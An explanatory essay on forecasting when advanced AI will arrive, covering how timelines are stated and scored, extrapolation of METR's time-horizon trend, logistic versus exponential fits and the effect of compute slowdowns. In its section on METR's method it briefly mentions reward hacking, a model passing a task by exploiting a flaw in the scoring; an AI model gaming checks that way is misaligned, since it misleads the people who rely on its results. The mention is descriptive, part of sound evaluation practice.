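# Evidence for forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, and how far trend extrapolation can support them

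## What a forecast of advanced AI claims, and how forecasts are judged

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. Company heads, academics, professional forecasters and small research groups all publish timelines, and their dates differ widely. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecast that AI able to replace the human researchers at an AI company would probably arrive in 2027. The median expert in a spring 2026 panel survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), put artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that does most cognitive work as well as people, at 2050. A 2023 survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), gave even odds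 that machines could beat people at every task by 2047, but even odds that they could take over every occupation only by 2116.

Part of that spread reflects real disagreement about how fast AI is improving, but much of it arises because people forecast different events, attach different conditions, or summarise similar beliefs with different numbers.

### One forecast, several dates

A timeline for advanced AI is a probability distribution over arrival years, and no serious forecaster claims to know the exact year. It gives some chance to next year, some to the year after, and so on, usually with a long tail of later years. Here is an invented example.

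| Year of arrival | Probability |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% |
| 2028 | 16% |
| 2029 | 12% |
| 2030 | 10% |
| 2031 | 8% |
| 2032–2041, spread evenly | 24% |
| 2042–2061, spread evenly | 10% |

The mode, or most likely year, is 2027. The median, the year by which the cumulative probability reaches 50%, is 2030. The mean, which weights every year by its probability, is around 2033. All three describe the same belief. Although 2027 is the most likely year, the forecaster thinks the event has only a 20% chance of happening then.

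The three numbers differ because the distribution is skewed toward later dates. An event that has not happened yet cannot arrive before today, but it can arrive very late. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) found the same skew across respondents, who could pick any year up to 5000. In one of its four groups, the median answer for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040, but a few very late answers pulled the mean to 2073. If a forecaster allows any chance of "never", the mean does not exist, which is a good reason to report medians.

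A published median can also slip by a year or so just because time has passed, without the forecaster changing their mind. Suppose 2027 ends and the event has not happened. The forecaster in the table removes the top row, rescales the rest to add up to 100%, and now has a median in 2031.

The best-known confusion over these numbers concerns a scenario published in April 2025. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, narrated the next few years period by period, with superhuman AI arriving in 2027. In November 2025 they added a note saying that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, gives the figures in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. At publication, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had a median of 2028 for AGI, and the forecaster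 Eli Lifland had 2031. By January 2026 their medians had moved to December 2030 and January 2035. Several newspapers compared the old mode with a new median and so overstated the change; Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years. The year in the title added to the confusion, and the group concedes that it had not displayed its old medians very prominently.

Another problem with treating a scenario as a forecast is that it combines many details. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the writers picked what seemed most likely for the large questions, then had to fill in specifics they thought improbable. He gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the story's AI systems end up with. If ten independent details each have an 80% chance of coming true, the chance that all of them do is only 11%, so a reader who grades the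 whole story as right or wrong will nearly always mark it wrong.

### The event behind the date

These milestones recur in the forecasting literature. The AI Futures Project uses the first three in its forecasts, and it adopted the third, TED-AI, from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

| Milestone | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
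| Superhuman AI Researcher | An AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI matches or beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| AGI | AI can do most cognitive work about as well as people; the exact bar varies by author |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
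| Full automation of labour | For every occupation, machines could do the job better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Transformative AI | AI changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution |
| Superintelligence | AI far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

HLMI covers every task, including physical ones, so slow progress in robotics could delay it until years after TED-AI. The same people, using the same evidence, also give different probabilities for neighbouring rows. Lifland and colleagues all thought a Superhuman AI Researcher likely at some point in 2027, but their probabilities for TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

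Forecasts can use the same label for different events. Müller and Bostrom used "HLMI" for a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Grace and colleagues use it for machines that do *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a far higher bar. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, at one point gives the older definition when reporting the newer survey's result. Language models drafted most of that review, under human direction and checking.

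The same review separates three stages: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; it is then built into products and workflows; and finally it affects productivity, jobs or security. Suppose a computer scientist and an economist agree that the first AGI-level system will arrive in 2030 and that businesses will take fifteen years to reorganise around it. The computer scientist might forecast "AGI by 2030" while the economist forecasts "no major labour impact until 2045". Sarma and colleagues use these two dates to argue that both forecasts can be right. People also disagree about how long the gap will be. Factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains, but software spreads much faster than wiring, and capable AI might help with its own adoption.

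Definitions that mention cost or jobs mix these stages. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper that sorts AGI definitions into families, points out that a system can displace a worker by being cheap and scalable, without matching human cognition. It concludes that an economic definition may suit a labour forecast but does not directly measure what a machine can do.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six events that people have in mind when they discuss timelines. They include a system with particular capabilities, an impact in the physical world, AI taking over AI research, and a "point of no return" after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. The point of no return could come well before any change an outsider would notice.

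Some of the disagreement remains even when definitions are clear. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

### What makes a forecast testable

Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) write in *Forecasting AI Progress* that a forecast is generally valuable only if what it predicts is well specified and can be evaluated unambiguously. In practice, that requires a dated event, a rule for deciding whether it has happened, a probability, and the conditions under which the forecast applies.

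Many prominent statements lack at least one of these. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make this prediction checkable and finds two problems. First, it would be slow and difficult to judge whether some kinds of automation had happened, especially if a company kept its strongest systems in-house. Second, it is unclear what probability Anthropic meant, because "we expect" suggests more than 50% but some of the company's other statements do not.

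The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI much more carefully for its panel, as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Fixing the human baseline at 2025 keeps the standard from shifting as people work with better tools. AGI counts as having arrived once more than half of the panelists agree that such a system exists. This vote guarantees an answer, but it also makes the forecast partly about what the panelists will come to think.

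Their answer also shows how much a condition can change a forecast. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100, and the median date of 2050 applies only if that happens. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 80% of 50%, or 40%. This is a rough figure because the two medians may come from different people. The overall chance reaches 50% at the 62.5% mark of the conditional distribution, which lies between 2050 and 2065, the panel's dates for 50% and 75%.

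Other conditions are about what happens in the world. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume, for HLMI, that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The 2027 forecast from Lifland and colleagues assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Such assumptions can change whether an event seems likely. For example, a forecaster might give an event a 60% chance of happening by the end of 2027 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and put the chance of a slowdown at 25%. The overall probability would then be 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10%, or 47.5%, which makes the event slightly unlikely even though the forecaster's view of the technology is the same. If a slowdown did happen, the 60% forecast couldn't be judged right or wrong, because its condition wouldn't have been met.

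### Scoring probabilities

Weather forecasters had to work out how to grade probabilities long before AI forecasters did. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts informative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which days are more likely to be rainy.

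The usual score comes from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). Its common form for yes-or-no questions is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all questions, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

If one forecaster gives an event a 20% chance, another gives it 70%, and it happens, the first scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and the second scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.04 and 0.49. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

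Because the score squares the error, forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. If the true chance is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when p equals q, so exaggerating or hedging makes the expected score worse. Better information also leads to a lower, and so better, score. The forecaster who always says 30% averages 0.21. Another who says 90% on a quarter of days and 10% on the rest, and is right about those odds, is also perfectly calibrated but averages 0.09.

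But this holds only on average, so judging forecasters takes many questions. In the example above, the outcome favours the 70% forecaster by 3.5 to 1, which is only modest evidence, because events correctly given a 20% chance still happen one time in five. Even over twenty independent questions at 70%, a perfectly calibrated forecaster could easily see anywhere from ten to eighteen come true. Questions about AI are also rarely independent. If progress in general is fast for a year, a dozen benchmark forecasts will all miss in the same direction, and those misses are much weaker evidence than a dozen independent ones.

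### Judging a method before the event

There is not yet any outcome against which to check forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Experts consulted by Gruetzemacher and colleagues put validating partly unresolved forecasts among the highest priorities for research on AI forecasting. Short-term questions help a little. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, for instance, reviews predictions about a single year. But Sarma and colleagues warn that someone can be well calibrated on next year's test scores and badly calibrated on a vaguely defined event decades away.

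People can examine a forecast's evidence and method. Published dates for advanced AI rest on five kinds of evidence. Some forecasters extrapolate a measured trend. Others build models that combine trends with judgements about quantities nobody has measured. AI companies measure how much their own systems speed up their research. Researchers answer surveys. Standing panels, often including superforecasters (people picked for their accuracy on earlier questions), give probabilities and revise them as news comes in. Four indirect tests apply in some form to all five.

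A measure has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. Sarma and colleagues cite a finding about MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. When one of the answer options was hidden, GPT-4 could guess the missing text 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions in training. Rising MMLU scores could therefore partly reflect exposure to the exam. A related concern is external validity, which is whether results on test tasks hold for work outside the test.

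One test of a forecasting method is whether it predicts data it has not seen, since a curve with enough freedom will fit any set of past points. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give an example of a successful prediction. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their 1995 textbook, plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onward, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would pass Garry Kasparov's level in 1997. This is only one case, and successful predictions are more likely to be remembered than failed ones. It also had an advantage that AGI forecasts lack, because chess ratings directly measure the ability being forecast and put people and programs on one scale.

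*How much does the forecast change under other reasonable assumptions?* Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model estimates when transformative AI will arrive partly by comparison with the computing power of the human brain. Estimates of that power differ by orders of magnitude, and Sarma and colleagues report that modest changes to the biological inputs can move the predicted date by decades. The date therefore mostly reflects the choice of inputs.

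Outsiders can check a forecast if its data and code are published and someone has the time and motive to look for mistakes. In July 2025 Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to errors in the model published alongside *AI 2027*. But Sarma and colleagues found that nobody had systematically reproduced the most influential timeline models. Measurements made inside AI companies are harder to check because the most informative records, such as internal productivity figures and logs of code changes, belong to the companies whose progress is being measured.

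## How extending a trend line produces a date

Trend extrapolation is the simplest of the five kinds of evidence. A forecaster plots past measurements of AI ability against time, fits a line to them, and extends it to see when it reaches a chosen level. The arithmetic is quick, and most of the disagreement is about the inputs.

Forecasters usually extend the trend in time horizon, a measure from METR, a research non-profit. An AI's 50% time horizon is the length of software task it has an even chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes human professionals.

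### From a line to a date

The forecaster picks a measure and a start date, and ignores anything earlier. The next step is to take the logarithm of each measurement and fit a straight line. Steady doubling looks like a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the slope gives the doubling time. The forecaster then picks a threshold that stands for the event and finds where the line crosses it:

crossing date = start + doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current value)

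Here "start" is the date of the current value, and the logarithm is the number of doublings still to go.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gave a 50% time horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025. Suppose the threshold is a month of human work, or 167 hours (10,020 minutes). That is about 31.3 times the model's horizon, or about five doublings (log₂ 31.3 ≈ 4.97). METR reports three doubling times, depending on how far back the fit goes, and each gives a different date. A threshold of a working year, or 2,000 hours, is 8.55 doublings away.

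| Fit starts in | Doubling time | 167 hours | 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 | December 2027 |
| 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 | December 2028 |
| 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 | June 2030 |

Doubling the threshold adds only one doubling time to the forecast. If the threshold should be two months of work instead of one, the date is three months later on the fastest line and six and a half months later on the slowest. An error in the doubling time is multiplied by the number of doublings needed to reach the threshold. If the true doubling time is ten days longer than the estimate, the forecast is 50 days too early for a month of work (167 hours) and 85 days too early for a year (2,000 hours). For the same reason, the three lines are 17 months apart at a month of work and 30 months apart at a year.

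Thresholds can be wrong by much more than a factor of two, though. A forecaster may not know whether automating AI research requires AI that can do month-long tasks or ten-year tasks. Those lengths are nearly seven doublings apart, which adds up to about two and a half years even if each doubling takes only 131 days.

The current value is uncertain too. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. With a doubling time of 131 days, starting from the low end moves the 167-hour date four months later, and starting from the high end moves it five months earlier. Uncertainty in the doubling time, which has an interval of 107 to 161 days, moves the date by about as much.

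In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) ran the same procedure on METR's data in October 2026, but extended the fitted line itself instead of starting from one model. At 50% success, their line reaches 167 hours in September 2027 when fitted to data since 2023, and in November 2028 when fitted to data since 2019. The second date is later than the table's, partly because recent models sit above the line fitted since 2019, so a forecast that starts from the line starts lower. Requiring 80% success moved the two dates to September 2028 and August 2030. Resampling the models 10,000 times gave a range of April 2027 to February 2028 for the September 2027 date. That range reflects how much the date depends on which models were in the fit, but not on which tasks METR happened to use.

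### Choosing the measure and the start date

The measure has to be able to keep growing, which rules out the percentage of questions an AI gets right, because it stops at 100. It also helps if people can relate the measure's units to the event being forecast. Epoch AI's capabilities index, a single score built from many benchmarks, covers more kinds of ability than METR's tasks, but nobody knows what score would amount to automating a job. METR's time horizons have an obvious unit, which is probably much of their appeal.

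But the formula treats every doubling as the same amount of progress, which is doubtful. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. When Nguyen and Fithian allowed the relationship to curve, they found that difficulty hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though the formula counts both as 3.3 doublings. They also see no reason to expect longer tasks to follow the same pattern as the current ones. The longest tasks in the suite take people about 30 hours, so a 167-hour threshold is well beyond anything METR has measured.

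None of this disproves the upward trend, and Nguyen and Fithian accept that the growth is exponential. When they plotted each system's estimated ability directly, without converting it into human time, the rescaled points were almost identical to METR's. The doubtful step is the final conversion of a point further up the line into an amount of human work, such as "a month of work".

Starting the trend line in 2019 uses the most data, but it averages over GPT-2 and systems built in quite different ways. Starting it in 2024 follows recent progress but relies on few models, and METR gives no uncertainty interval for that fit.

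Short fits also depend more on the details of the test. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the fit since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for the fit since 2024. It stayed at 196 days for the fit since 2019, though METR had to reuse its old estimates for the three earliest models. With the older figures (a doubling time of 165 days, and 289 minutes for Opus 4.5), the formula gives March 2028 for a month of work. Revising the test moved that date to September 2027, six months earlier, without any change in the AI systems.

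Anyone who looks at the plot before choosing where the fit begins may also be tempted to start at the steepest recent stretch, which is usually steep partly by chance.

### How simple trends have done in other technologies

The case for extrapolation rests mostly on its record with other technologies. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected cost and production figures for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, and tested six rules by hindcasting, which means fitting a rule to the data available at some past date and comparing its forecast with what happened next. The best rule was Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, did almost as well. A more complicated rule that combined the two fitted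 past data well but predicted so badly that the researchers dropped it from the final comparison.

Tests on past data also show how quickly such forecasts become imprecise. Using prices up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues projected that home solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

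Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out why the range widens. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it moves by a fixed amount each year plus a random shock, and the shocks never wear off. If the forecaster estimates the drift from m years of changes and forecasts τ years ahead, the expected squared error grows in proportion to

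τ + τ²/m

The error in an extrapolated trend has two sources. One is future shocks, which would cause error even if the forecaster knew the true trend. The other is error in the estimated slope, which matters more the further the line is extended. The second source becomes the larger one when the forecast covers more years than the data. With five years of data, the typical error twenty years ahead is about nine times the error one year ahead.

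In more than 6,000 hindcasts for 53 technologies, errors grew at roughly the predicted rate. They were larger than the simple version of the model predicts, because good and bad years tend to come in runs, so the model needed a correction. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless. Longer fitting windows gave better forecasts, up to 16 years, the longest that could be tested properly. This is a point in favour of starting the AI trend line in 2019.

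It is less clear how much of this carries over to AI. Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies that were clearly improving, which excluded nuclear power, whose cost was rising. Over horizons longer than about eleven years, progress tended to fall short of the forecasts. They also found that technologies that improve faster are less predictable. DNA sequencing, the fastest of the 53, got cheaper by a factor of about 2.3 a year. METR's time horizons have grown about 3.6-fold a year since 2019 and nearly sevenfold a year since 2023. The comparison is loose because cost and task length are different things, but it puts AI outside the range where the method has been tested. Those tests also covered the prices of things that already existed, not predictions of when a rising number will turn into a new ability.

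The best-known argument of this kind for AI is *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He called it "strikingly plausible" that models could do an AI researcher's job by 2027, and wrote that believing this required only "believing in straight lines on a graph". He measured progress in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, and counted it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. In about four years, models had gone from GPT-2, which he compared to a preschooler, to GPT-4, which he compared to a smart high-schooler. He expected effective compute to grow by another three to six orders of magnitude in the next four years, and reasoned that a second jump of the same size would produce something like an expert worker.

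But the straight lines in that argument track effective compute, and the threshold is an analogy with human ages and jobs. No one has measured how many orders of magnitude separate a high-schooler from a researcher. His range for the pace is also wide. If the jump requires six orders of magnitude, it would take four years at the fast end and eight at the slow end.

### Exponential and logistic curves

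Nothing grows exponentially for ever. Many processes follow a logistic curve instead, which rises exponentially at first, slows, and levels off at a ceiling. Its formula is

L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where L is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate, and m is the midpoint, or inflection point, where the curve is at half its ceiling and begins to bend over.

Exponential and logistic curves are almost impossible to tell apart early on. When a logistic curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling, the exponential that matched it at the start is only 11% higher. At the midpoint, the exponential is twice as high. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 spans more than a factor of four, so an 11% gap would be undetectable and even a factor of two could be missed for a while. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives this difficulty as a reason for fitting an exponential. METR had seen no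 slowdown, and with data from only the early part of a logistic curve, tiny changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) that the slowdown might already have begun. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, and it placed the inflection point at 6 June 2025. The curve matched the data more closely than METR's exponential did, but they measured the match in raw minutes, which gives most of the weight to the few newest models, and used the same data they had fitted. They said that data alone couldn't rule out either shape and that they weren't offering a forecast.

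Still, the curve implies a ceiling. Two models released on either side of that June date, o3 and Grok 4, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes on METR's original tasks. If the inflection point was at around 100 minutes, the ceiling was at around 200. Opus 4.5, which was not in the paper's data, came out at 289 minutes on the same tasks, though its uncertainty interval included 200. The single logistic curve was proved wrong within months, when a model from April 2026 came out at 17.4 hours. METR warns that its figures above 16 hours are unreliable, but no plausible correction would bring that one down to around 200 minutes.

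Their second model has held up better. It treats ability as the product of two technologies, the base language model and the training that teaches it to reason step by step, each with its own logistic curve. The estimated inflection points are November 2024 for the base model and June 2026 for reasoning. Ge and colleagues proved that a product of several staggered logistic curves grows roughly exponentially, though at a gradually slowing rate, until the last one levels off. A straight line on METR's chart could therefore come from a series of separate inventions, each adding gains as those from the previous one run out. Extending the line then assumes that the next invention will arrive on time. That assumption has some support, since such inventions have been common over the past decade, but it is different from assuming that a single process will continue.

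### When the inputs stop growing

Wright's law and Moore's law performed about equally well in the hindcasts because, as Nagy and colleagues explained, production had itself been growing exponentially in almost every industry. If cost depends on cumulative production, and production doubles at regular intervals, then cost will fall at a steady rate and appear to depend on time alone. The follow-up *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law produced a large error, the other usually did too, and in the same direction. Such data can't show what would happen to cost if production stopped growing.

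For AI, the obvious input is computing power, or compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model of the connection. A system's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, which need compute as well, and as long as compute grows steadily, algorithmic efficiency settles into growing at a proportional rate. Both time horizons and compute grew at roughly constant rates between 2019 and 2025. Put together, these give

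growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of compute

for some constant c. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon.

They then used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. On this path, models would reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% success the delay is longer, at seven years, because the 80% horizon is shorter to begin with and still has further to grow when the slowdown starts.

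As a check, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, where the algorithms stay the same and only the compute changes. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with compute in nearly a straight line, with some levelling off at the high end. They call this result consistent with the theory but not decisive. Most of the time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks rather than measured directly.

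The projected date depends heavily on whether better algorithms require more compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that 46% of time-horizon growth comes from algorithmic progress and the rest from compute, with a plausible range of 31% to 71% for the algorithmic share. Suppose compute growth had halved in November 2025, when the doubling time was 131 days. If algorithms kept improving at the old pace, total growth would fall to 73% of its former rate, the doubling time would rise to about 179 days, and a month-long horizon would come in May 2028. If algorithmic progress slowed along with compute, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model, the doubling time would be 262 days and the date would be June 2029.

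The model also assumes that AI systems will not do enough of the research to speed up algorithms without extra chips. If they do, a slowdown in compute need not slow the trend at all.

### The faster trend since 2024

The model assumes that time horizons grew at a constant rate up to 2025, but METR's fits show faster growth when they start from later dates. If compute kept growing at its old pace, something else must have sped up. The usual explanation is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Until late 2024, AI companies used most of their training compute to train models to predict text. Reinforcement learning began as a tiny share, so companies could multiply the compute they used for it while barely increasing the total.

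In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* pointed out that if the compute used for reasoning training, then a tiny share of the total, kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with total training compute within perhaps a year. After that it could grow only as fast as the total, about fourfold a year. The faster trend should then fade from around mid-2026, unless something else replaces it. Ge and colleagues' estimate of a June 2026 inflection point for reasoning is consistent with this.

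The dates depend on whether the 89-day doubling time lasts. If it does, the formula gives February 2027 for a month of work and December 2027 for a year of work. If the doubling time returns to 196 days in July 2026, the formula gives November 2027 and October 2029.

There have been a few chances to check the competing trend lines against later models. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that a large scale-up of reinforcement learning might have produced horizons of 8 hours by then. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Progress had sped up a bit, with the doubling time falling from 185 days in 2024 to about 135 in 2025, but Greenblatt thought the data could equally reflect a one-time jump with o3 in April, followed by a return to near the old rate.

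Malo and colleagues fitted a trend line only to leading models released before February 2025 and used it to predict results for the eight released afterwards. All eight beat the prediction, typically by a factor of 3.6, or nearly two doublings. Testing the line on later models gives better evidence than a close fit to old data, though a single speed-up in 2025 would put all eight above the line. Malo and colleagues add that the choice of models and changes in the mix of tasks may have contributed to the gap.

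METR's January 2026 figures can be tested in the same way. Starting from Opus 4.5, doubling times of 89, 131 and 196 days give horizons of roughly 16, 11 and 9 hours for a model released in mid-April 2026. The measured horizon was 17.4 hours, closest to the prediction from the 89-day doubling time. This is only weak support for the faster trend, because it comes from one model beyond the test's reliable range, and error in the starting value alone could account for much of the difference between the three predictions.

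It does suggest that the faster trend was still going in spring 2026. Epoch AI's argument implies a slowdown only a few months later, but METR's series ends with April's models, too early to show whether it happened. Newer models have scores on other scales, such as Epoch AI's index, but those scores aren't in hours, so they can't extend the line.

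## METR's time horizon, the most cited trend

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025 because individual benchmarks had become poor guides to long-run progress. Models soon get nearly everything on a given test right, and a score on one test has no clear relation to a score on another. METR instead measured tasks by how long they take people, which put models as far apart as GPT-2 and current coding agents on a single scale. The resulting chart spread widely. Nguyen and Fithian recount that *The New York Times* compared it to Moore's law and that campaigners used it to argue for slowing AI development.

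### The tasks and the human times

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the original suite of 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a collection of tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Seven came from RE-Bench and are machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. METR wrote the other 66, which are single steps that take 1 to 30 seconds, to measure models too weak to do anything longer. These five examples cover most of the range.

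| Task | Human time |
|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster on graphics chips | 8 hours |

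A computer program scores every task, so the tasks need clear success criteria.

To find out how long the HCAST tasks take, METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt them. They worked in the same environment as the AI systems, with their screens recorded, and earned bonuses for succeeding and for working quickly. METR then discarded the failed attempts and took the geometric mean of the successful times. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean suits times that differ by multiples, because one very slow person can't dominate the result.

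METR handled the other two sets differently. People working on RE-Bench problems had a fixed eight hours, so METR used the average score they reached in about that time as the pass mark. METR's own staff did the very short tasks and were timed only on the step itself, not on getting to know the project. Nobody produced a usable time for 21 HCAST tasks, so the researchers estimated one for each.

These choices introduce errors in both directions. Of 558 human attempts on the two longer sets, only 286 succeeded, and the people who failed or gave up would probably have needed longer than those who finished. Leaving them out makes tasks look shorter than they are. But contractors work slowly in a codebase they have never seen. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real issues from METR's code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. METR thinks its times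 probably overstate how long an expert would need.

### From success rates to a horizon

Each AI model works through a scaffold, which is software that lets it run commands, read the results and decide what to do next. In the original study, METR ran each model about eight times on every task, and it now runs each model six times. Every run counts as a pass or a fail. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a model passes by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

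Models pass less often as human time goes up, and METR describes the decline with a logistic curve:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, and h and β are fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Logistic regression picks the values of h and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely. Some tasks are close variants of one another, so METR gives each task in a large family less weight.

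Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon five times shorter, or 24 minutes. Then β is about 0.86, and the curve gives these success rates.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 88% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 36% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
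| 20 hours | 12% |

The model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, so it still has some chance on tasks that take people several times its horizon, and it sometimes fails far shorter ones. Extending the same curve to a 99% success rate gives a horizon of about 35 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take a great many very short tasks, and a handful of broken ones would make the result unreliable.

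The trend comes from a second fit, a straight line through the leading models' horizons. In an early version of their paper, Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 212 days. In a later version, which included OpenAI's o3, they estimated 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. They calculated the interval by randomly resampling the task families, tasks and runs 10,000 times and repeating the whole calculation each time. The doubling time for 80% horizons was almost the same, at 204 days.

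METR's first measurements covered nine models from 2023 and 2024, without the very short tasks, and showed horizons doubling about every six months. Using only the 2024 models cut the doubling time to about three months, and Kwa and colleagues concluded that any extrapolation would be shaky. They wrote the short tasks to extend the series back to 2019. The longer series gave a doubling time of 212 days, close to the recent series' 191, which was a good reason to believe in a single steady trend. But by January 2026, the fit since 2019 gave 196 days and the fit since 2023 gave 131.

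The long series also has little data at its early end. GPT-2's horizon of two seconds is based entirely on the single-step tasks. The model couldn't run in METR's scaffold, so the researchers assigned it a zero on all longer tasks, reasoning that the stronger GPT-3 had scored zero on them too. A trend line from 2019 to the present therefore connects a model that chose between file names to models that work on software projects for hours.

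### What a horizon does not mean

A two-hour time horizon refers to how long the tasks take a human, though people often read it as meaning that an AI can work on its own for two hours. AI agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, partly because they often write the code in one go.

Much of the 50% success rate at a model's time horizon reflects which tasks the model can do, not an even chance of success on each one, so repeating an attempt often won't help. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it passed about a third every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. In 83% of cases, an AI's repeated runs at a task all ended the same way, compared with about 60% expected if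 the runs had been independent.

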